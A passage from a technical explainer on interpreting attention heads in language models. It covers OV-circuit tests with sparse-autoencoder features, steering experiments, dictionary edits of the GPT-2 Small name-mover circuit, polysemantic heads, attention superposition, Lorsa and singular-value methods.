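The OV test predicts the first term. The second comes from moving attention, and the third arises only if both attention and the value change. For example, adding "Monday" might raise $a$ from 0.3 to 0.6 and $y$ from 0 to 2. Editing the value alone gives a change of 0.6, editing the key alone gives nothing, and editing both gives 1.2. If we held attention fixed while changing the value and then released it, we would credit attention with half of the effect, even though changing attention alone had none. Liu and Deng found that removing a single feature often changed attention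 in the next layer, which suggests that the third term won't always be negligible. Attention to other positions changes too, which adds further terms.

Finally, when the later layers are allowed to respond, they may compensate for the intervention. Makelov and colleagues studied head 10.0 in GPT-2 Small, one of the name movers that copy "Mary" in Wang and colleagues' sentence about Mary and John. They found that two name movers in layer 9 write "Mary" into the stream, where it enters head 10.0's queries and lowers that head's attention to "Mary". Removing the name from the layer 9 heads' output should therefore make head 10.0 attend more to "Mary" and replace some of what was lost. The final prediction could then change very little, even if the forecast for the layer 9 heads was right.

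The response of later layers can also vary from text to text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines how similar the downstream effects of intervening on a feature are across contexts. For a given head, $W_O W_V d$ is the same vector in every text, so any change in the direction of the effect has to come from elsewhere in the model. An average over many texts could hide effects that point in opposite directions, so the spread is worth reporting too.

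### The closest experiment so far

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to add or remove an SAE feature at a head's value input alone. The nearest is in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026), which used a steering vector, a direction added to the stream to change a model's behavior. This vector was the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, and it controlled whether chat models refused requests.

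They added the steering vector at every token position in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then blocked the routes by which it affects the model, one at a time. To block the value path, they subtracted the normalised vector from the value input of every head. They also froze either all attention weights or all value vectors as they would have been without steering. Freezing the value vectors removes more than subtraction because it also blocks the changes that earlier heads and MLPs made in response to the steering vector.

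| Blocked route | Average loss of steering effect (%) | Range over models and test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8.83 | 3 to 15 |
| The vector in value inputs | 47.00 | 17 to 86 |
| All changes to value vectors | 64.00 | 47 to 96 |
| The vector in MLP inputs | 45.17 | 23 to 76 |

The value path clearly matters here, and most of its effect comes from the vector itself. But the small figure for attention may owe something to the design. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ and a vector $s$ at every position, the attention score becomes

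$$(x_i + s)^\top M\,(x_j + s) = x_i^\top M x_j + s^\top M x_j + x_i^\top M s + s^\top M s.$$

The last two terms are the same for every source position $j$, so the softmax cancels them if we ignore differences in normalisation. Adding the vector at every position therefore hides most of its effect on the keys. An SAE feature that is active only at "Monday" would raise or lower the score of that one position, so the softmax would not cancel the change.

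The term $s^\top M x_j$ remains. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) shows that steering a model's queries changes attention only if it shifts some source positions' scores more than others. In its experiments, stronger steering drew attention away from important tokens more often.

Cheng and colleagues also ran the forward test on their vectors. One steering vector for Gemma 2 2B promoted no meaningful tokens directly, but several heads turned it into vectors that promoted words such as "prohibition" and "never". The researchers selected these words from each head's top 20, so the lists look tidier than the full top 20 would. They say the same calculation applies to SAE features, but they didn't test any. They also intervened on all heads at once, so the percentages don't show whether the prediction for any one head was right.

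### Editing a known circuit with dictionaries

Makelov and colleagues used dictionaries to intervene on the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 Small. They described each prompt by three attributes: the name the model should predict, the name that occurs twice, and which of the two comes first.

They began with dictionaries built from these labels. The vector for "the repeated name is John" is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. To edit an attribute, they subtracted the vector for the old value and added the vector for the new one:

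$$a' = a - u_\text{old} + u_\text{new}.$$

They compared each edit with replacing the activation with one from a prompt that differed only in the edited attribute. The score is the share of prompts for which the edit and the replacement lead the model to predict the same token. It was above 80 per cent throughout the circuit, so simple directions that control the model do exist. This leaves open whether SAEs find them.

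The researchers trained one set of SAEs on prompts for this task and another on ordinary web text. For each prompt, an algorithm chose which active features to remove and which to add from the reference prompt to bring the edited activation as close as possible to the reference. They used this method instead of relying on labels because an SAE might divide the information differently from a person.

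With the SAEs trained on the task, 2, 4 or 6 changes were enough to edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name to be predicted. For the repeated name, the test was often uninformative because the unedited model already agreed with the reference most of the time. The SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 or more changes for a noticeable effect. Edits that large sometimes discarded nearly the whole reconstruction, which is hardly different from replacing the activation outright.

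This result looks worse beside a control in which Makelov and colleagues trained more SAEs on the task but froze the decoder vectors at their random starting values. These SAEs did much worse than the ordinary task SAEs and about as well as the ones trained on web text. People nearly always use dictionaries trained on general text for the forward test. However, Makelov and colleagues didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively, and they studied only one task in one small model, so newer dictionaries may do better.

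Some of the edits changed value vectors in heads that help the name movers avoid the repeated name. These edits leave the head's own attention unchanged, so they are value-path interventions. However, the dictionary describes the vector after $W_V$ has been applied. The experiment can therefore show that a direction in the value vectors controls the model, but not that $W_V$ maps a feature in the residual stream to that direction.

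Makelov and colleagues also found a reason why an SAE's directions might differ from those a head uses. In the queries of head 10.0, the name to be predicted and the repeated name affect the model's output by similar amounts. Over a wide range of training settings, the SAEs found a feature for almost every name to be predicted, but for no more than 22 of the repeated names. The vectors for the repeated names are slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the vectors for the names to be predicted, the SAEs found more of the missing features, which suggests that stronger features keep SAEs from learning weaker ones. A researcher testing the head with this dictionary would have no direction to test for most of the repeated names.

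The second reason is that the SAEs often split the order of the names, which has only two values, across ten or more features. Each feature is active on a small and mostly separate group of prompts with no clear meaning. A value-path test of one of these features could succeed on that feature's prompts, but the feature would be inactive on all the others, so there would be nothing to remove.

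## When a single head or a single direction is the wrong unit

When SAEs split one attribute across many features, as Makelov and colleagues' SAEs did with the order of the names, we learn little about how a head uses the attribute from testing any one feature. Studying a single head has the same problem, because one head can do several unrelated things and several heads can contribute to the same task.

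### A head with three behaviors

Luger and colleagues found a clear case in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had described the head as one that measures line width. On a broad sample of text it turned out to do three things:

- **Lines.** From a newline, the head attends to the previous newline. It computes the width of the current line, with help from heads in the layer before it that count characters.
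- **Years.** In 1776, it attends from the second token, "776", to the first, "1".
- **Long words.** In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

Behaviors that look different to a person could still produce similar vectors inside the head. To check, the researchers plotted the query, key and output vectors of the token pairs with the largest outputs, each set along the directions in which it varied most. In all three plots the pairs fell into clusters that matched the behaviors. The researchers use such plots only to generate hypotheses, since two clusters can differ in a way that has no effect on attention. The weights also suggested that the behaviors are distinct inside the head, because the features most strongly connected to a feature for years through the head's QK circuit were all about years.

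Many heads probably have several functions. Kissane and colleagues estimated that at least 90 per cent of heads in GPT-2 Small do. The successor head L12H0 also completes acronyms. But polysemanticity means something different in a head than in an MLP neuron. A neuron multiplies its activation, a single number, by a fixed output vector. If it is active for both Korean text and academic citations, this is superposition by definition, because later layers receive the same vector in both cases and need other neurons to tell them apart.

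A head can write in more than one direction. It maps two features $d_1$ and $d_2$ to $W_O W_V d_1$ and $W_O W_V d_2$, which can point in different directions, and a head with 128 dimensions can write up to 128 linearly independent vectors. Later layers could then use this head's output alone to distinguish cases where it joined a year from cases where it joined a word. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, but they haven't determined whether this is true of the line-width head.

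If a single head is the wrong unit, the OV test still works for each feature, but someone who tested only newline features would miss the features for years and long words.

Luger and colleagues suggest a more direct demonstration, which nobody has yet carried out on this head. It would involve finding weights for three separate heads, each with one of the behaviors, that together reproduce the original head's output. An OV matrix is easy to write as a sum of three matrices, but attention is harder to divide. The original head's attention weights sum to one across all positions, while each of the three new heads would have its own set of weights summing to one. If a newline and part of a year competed for the same query's attention in the original head, they would no longer compete after the split.

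### One rule for many features

Some heads have a single function that no single direction can describe. A head that copies 200 features has 200 correct entries in its table of weights, and a feature-by-feature test gives 200 separate results that a person would summarize as "it copies". Luger and colleagues think the multiple-choice head, which seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, may be one function of high rank. Researchers have little experience with such functions, since each feature of an MLP transcoder reads from one direction and writes to one.

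Testing a whole family of features together can show whether there is a rule. Put the decoder vectors of the seven weekday features side by side as the columns of $D$, and stack the encoder vectors of the output features in the order that the hypothesis predicts, so that "Tuesday" is in Monday's row. The table

$$T = E\,W_O W_V D$$

should then have its largest values on the diagonal. Before comparing them, one should subtract the average of each row and column and add back the overall average. Suppose that every weekday feature excites its successor with a weight of 0.8 and every other weekday with 0.5. Tested alone, "Monday" seems to activate the whole week. Subtracting the averages removes the part that all weekdays share and leaves only the preference for the next day.

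The seven days can be matched with seven outputs in 5,040 ways, so one can also count how many matchings give a larger diagonal sum than the predicted one. A head that only promotes days of the week in general would give about the same sum for every matching.

Even seven successes don't prove that there is one rule. If the seven decoder vectors are linearly independent, a matrix can send each of them anywhere, and it could turn Monday into Tuesday, Tuesday into Wednesday and Wednesday into Sunday. The result is more interesting if the family occupies fewer dimensions than it has members. Suppose the days lie evenly spaced on a circle, with $d_i = (\cos i\theta,\ \sin i\theta)^\top$ and $\theta = 360°/7$. Then

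$$d_{i+1} = 2\cos\theta\; d_i - d_{i-1},$$

so "Wednesday" is about 1.25 times "Tuesday" minus "Monday". A linear map has to respect this. If it turns Monday into Tuesday and Tuesday into Wednesday, it must turn Wednesday into 1.25 times "Wednesday" minus "Tuesday", which is "Thursday". Two facts fix the other five, and the rule is a rotation by one seventh of a turn.

The same reasoning applies to the ten last-digit features that Gould and colleagues sent through L12H0. If these features consisted only of waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, like the directions Feucht and colleagues used for steering, they would span five dimensions, and the head's outputs for the digits 0 to 4 would determine its outputs for 5 to 9. Computing how many dimensions hold most of the ten vectors' combined squared length would test this, though only approximately, because real decoder vectors are noisy.

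One number can summarise the family for copying within the same directions. Using half of the features, we can choose the scale factor $c$ that brings $cD$ as close as possible to $W_O W_V D$, then measure how much of the output $cD$ leaves unexplained for the other half. If the remainder is small, the head multiplies the whole family by $c$. If it is large, the head may still copy into another part of the stream, and one has to use the table $T$ instead.

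It is unclear how many dimensions a typical function needs. Luger and colleagues suggest that most may need two to six dimensions, few enough for people to study directly, but that some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

### One function in several heads

The opposite problem is attention superposition, the hypothesis that one attention function is spread over several heads. As a toy example, let $u$ and $w$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $u$ means "Tuesday" and $w$ means something unrelated. Given "Monday", one head writes $u + 3w$ and another writes $u - 3w$. Each output has a cosine of only 0.32 with $u$, so both heads fail the test, but their sum is $2u$, which points exactly in the "Tuesday" direction.

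A natural remedy is to add the heads' outputs before interpreting them:

$$y = \sum_h A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, d.$$

The sum test needs attention weights from real text or an assumption about them, although the test was meant to work without them. If both heads in the example attend equally to "Monday", the unrelated parts cancel. But with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the sum is $0.9u + 0.9w$, and its cosine with "Tuesday" is 0.71.

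Luger and colleagues suspect that real models do something like this, but they know of no confirmed example in a large language model. They would accept as an example a behavior that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when a few heads are examined together. The behavior might also come from the weak activity of many heads, each of which appears to do something else when strongly active. Small models built for the purpose show forms of attention superposition. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* cites one in which two heads share five attention functions. But Luger and colleagues doubt that these toy models, including their own, capture anything that occurs in real heads.

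One view is that the heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku decide where to break a line can still be studied individually, because each is interpretable on its own even though they implement a complex behavior together. But testing one head can still mislead when heads cooperate this way. Suppose a model stored a character count as a point on a circle, with one head writing the horizontal coordinate and another writing the vertical one. Most horizontal positions belong to two points on the circle, so a readout of the first head would confuse two counts, although the sum of both outputs identifies the count exactly.

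### Replacing heads with one-direction units

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, tries to undo both polysemanticity and superposition by training a replacement for a whole attention layer. The replacement has thousands of small units. Each has an attention pattern, but it reads only one direction $r$ and writes only one direction $w$, so its output at position $i$ is

$$z_i\, w, \qquad\text{with}\qquad z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, r^\top x_j .$$

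Training makes the sum of the units match the original layer's output, and only the units with the largest $z_i$ may contribute at each position. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of a layer, with 64 active at each position. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads of a layer, with 128 active.

This changes the OV test considerably. A unit's OV matrix is $w r^\top$, so sending a feature through it gives

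$$w r^\top d = (r^\top d)\, w .$$

The output lies along $w$ for every input, so its cosine with a later feature is the same for "Monday" as for "breakfast", apart from the sign. One can interpret $w$ once and then look for input features with a large dot product with $r$. The vector $r$ acts as an encoder vector for the unit's input, much like the pulled-back vector $p_m$ in the reverse test.

Some of the units are easy to understand. One in Pythia-160M reads features for the token "you" and writes to a feature that promotes "you" when the current token matches the one before an earlier "you". In Llama-3.1-8B, six units carry the two numbers in "36+62=" to the final position. For 36, one responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, but no single unit represents it, so even with smaller units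 one may have to test several together.

The broader evidence is mixed. GPT-4o wrote explanations of the units and of SAE features trained on the same layers, then used the explanations to predict activity on other texts. Of 24 comparisons, the units scored higher in six, the SAE features scored higher in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. Scoring about as well as SAE features is a modest result if random networks can also score well on such measures.

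It is less clear what we can learn about the original heads from the units. The researchers estimated how much each head contributes to each unit and counted how many heads it takes to supply 90 per cent of it. According to the paper's appendix, about half of the units in Pythia-160M come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. This conflicts with the main text, which says that only about 25 per cent are spread over several heads.

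Neither figure establishes superposition. The "you" unit gets almost equal contributions from heads 5.0 and 5.7, but both are induction heads, and each might well pass a copying test on its own. That would make them redundant, whereas superposition would require a function that neither head shows alone.

Luger and colleagues object that one-direction units break up functions that belong together. A rule such as copying needs a separate unit for each thing it copies. The published examples fit this criticism, since they include separate induction units for "ve", surnames, abbreviations and Italian text. A researcher who found these units one by one would still have to notice that they follow a single rule.

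The units are also not fully independent, because groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama share one set of query and key matrices. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers made these matrices smaller than in the original heads. The units' attention patterns also differ partly from those of the original heads. Units that had to use the original query and key matrices left 12.4 per cent of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, against 11.3 per cent for units that learned their own from scratch. Learning new matrices should help if the original heads mix several functions, but a unit's attention to a word may then come from a computation that the model doesn't perform.

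### Directions chosen by the matrix

All of these tests start with directions that came from activations. One can instead ask the OV matrix which directions it treats as important. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of one-direction maps,

$$W_O W_V = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top ,$$

where the reading directions $v_r$ are perpendicular to each other, as are the writing directions $u_r$. The singular value $\sigma_r$ is the gain for $v_r$. No text or dictionary is necessary, and a known feature $d$ can still be sent through, since its output is $\sum_r \sigma_r (v_r^\top d)\, u_r$.

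The method is limited because features needn't be perpendicular and the decomposition may not be unique. The four-feature head from earlier turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "Tuesday" into "Wednesday", each with a gain of 1. One valid decomposition uses these pairs. Another turns $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ into $(e_2 + e_3)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ into $(e_2 - e_3)/\sqrt{2}$, and a computer could return either. Exact ties are unlikely in a trained model, but when singular values are close, a small change in the matrix can rotate the singular vectors a long way. This is most likely in heads that treat many features alike, such as copying heads. The subspace that the tied directions span is stable, so it is safer to measure how much of a feature lies in it than to label each vector.

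*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to OV matrices in the last four layers of the image encoder of CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space. Because captions share the space, the paper can describe each writing direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases from a large list. (It uses row vectors, so its right singular vectors are the writing directions $u_r$ here.) The algorithm picks phrases that match the part of the vector not yet explained and that also resemble the phrases already chosen. The phrases for one direction included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", and those for another included "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos".

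The researchers tested the labels by editing the model. They used the Waterbirds test, which shows birds against the wrong backgrounds, such as a land bird at sea. They used a language model to pick out the directions whose phrases described backgrounds, then set those directions' singular values to zero.

| Edit | Accuracy, all images (%) | Accuracy, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
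| Random directions removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole background heads removed | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background directions removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

Removing single directions worked much better than removing random ones, but only slightly better than removing whole heads. Suppressing directions related to violence and nudity had less effect, raising the retrieval of safe captions for unsafe images only from 38.9 to 40.4 per cent. Even with 50 phrases, the algorithm couldn't rebuild every direction perfectly, though replacing the directions in the last layer with their reconstructions hardly affected classification.

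These results mainly cover what the heads write, so they don't test whether a head turns a given input into a given output. CLIP's late layers are also easier to label, because their outputs go almost directly into an embedding space shared with captions. The middle layers of a language model have no comparable source of labels.

Language models have given less consistent results. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia-6.9B prompts that state a falsehood and then ask for the fact. They measured which heads favour each answer and turned the singular vectors of those heads' OV matrices into token scores. Head 20.18 strongly favours the fact when the answer is a place or a language, and its high-scoring tokens were about places and languages. Head 21.7 mainly affects answers that are organisations, but its high-scoring tokens were about food, clothing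 and hobbies.

Head 24.5 favoured the falsehood for places and the fact for languages, and nearly all its tokens were about English-speaking Commonwealth countries. That topic fits, but it doesn't explain why the effect changes sign. The paper's notation also leaves it unclear whether the scored vectors are the head's reading or writing directions. The paper writes the matrix as $W_O W_V$ and scores the vectors in $V$, which would be reading directions in the column convention and writing directions in the row convention.

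There is a theoretical argument that singular vectors should match features, but it concerns attention scores. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) study the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$. They added an attention head to the toy model of superposition and trained it to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the query and another in the key. The top singular vectors aligned with those two features. When they chose 20 pairs from 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 40 features in the pairs aligned with singular vectors.

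They also proved that for a single pair, the query-side singular vector is proportional to

$$(XX^\top)^{-1} x_1 ,$$

where $x_1$ is the chosen feature and the columns of $X$ are all the features that can occur there. This is the feature's own direction if the features are spread evenly, or if the chosen feature is perpendicular to all the others. For the two overlapping features from the first section, $(1, 0)^\top$ and $(0.6, 0.8)^\top$, the formula gives $(1, -0.75)^\top$, exactly the encoder vector of the first feature. Where features overlap, then, a singular vector resembles the direction that detects a feature more than the direction that represents it. In the toy model the difference disappeared, because the features that mattered to the head became perpendicular to all the others.

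Franco and colleagues also report evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia that a few pairs of singular vectors account for most of an attention score, as their theory predicts. These results don't necessarily apply to the OV matrix, which affects the model's loss through the content it moves rather than by choosing among positions.

### Parts that span heads

Parameter decomposition doesn't take heads as given at all. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of one-direction pieces called subcomponents,

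$$W = \sum_c a_c b_c^\top ,$$

where $W$ holds the weights of all the heads in a layer, so that one subcomponent can extend over several heads.

Many such sums exist, and the method is trained to find one in which few subcomponents matter on any given text. The model's output must stay the same when the others are removed in any combination, including combinations that an adversary picks to do the most damage. This requirement responds to Luger and colleagues' worry about decompositions in general, that an arbitrary choice of parts may not reflect how the model works. It also seems to prevent the method from splitting one mechanism into many. As the method's capacity grew eightfold, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew with the dictionary.

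In the second attention layer, most of the query and key subcomponents had weight in every head. The researchers call this only weak evidence of shared computation, so they traced some behaviors in detail. As in many models, one head attends mostly to the previous token, but other heads in the layer do so too. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on more than 96 per cent of tokens, interact most strongly at short distances in several heads. Removing that query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

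Another behavior was more local, occurring mostly in one head and to a lesser extent in a second. A query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" works with a key subcomponent for "it", and the pair often produces attention from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

If several heads attend to the previous token, they could all be copying the same information. To check this, the researchers compared the subspaces that the heads' OV matrices read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary. Even random subspaces overlap. If all directions count equally, two random $r$-dimensional subspaces of a $D$-dimensional stream have an expected overlap of $r/D$, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1. The subspaces the heads read from overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and the subspaces they write to overlapped about as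 much as random ones or slightly more.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe these effects as very weak. They tentatively suggest that the heads read mostly different information, perhaps because together they can carry more than one head could. They haven't checked what the model does with the values in later layers. They prefer to reserve "superposition" for layers that implement more computations than they have heads, and the sharing they found doesn't require that.

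To run the OV test with subcomponents, one would first compute $b_c^\top d$ for each value subcomponent to find which of them respond to the feature. One value subcomponent in this layer is active on words for position in time, such as "December" and "2002", so a feature for months should have a large dot product with it. The next step is to see which output subcomponents it connects to, and through which heads. For a value subcomponent $a_c b_c^\top$ and an output subcomponent $p_k q_k^\top$, the connection through head $h$ is

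$$(q_k^h)^\top a_c^h ,$$

where the superscript selects the coordinates that belong to that head. Summing over heads again requires their attention weights. Unlike singular vectors, these directions also depend on the text used to find them, so a mechanism that the text rarely exercises may not get a subcomponent of its own.

The overlap results matter even when testing ordinary heads. If previous-token heads read different subspaces, a "Monday" feature could have a low gain in the strongest head and still reach the next position through another head in the same layer. Before concluding that the layer drops the feature, one has to test every head in the layer that attends to the "Monday" position.
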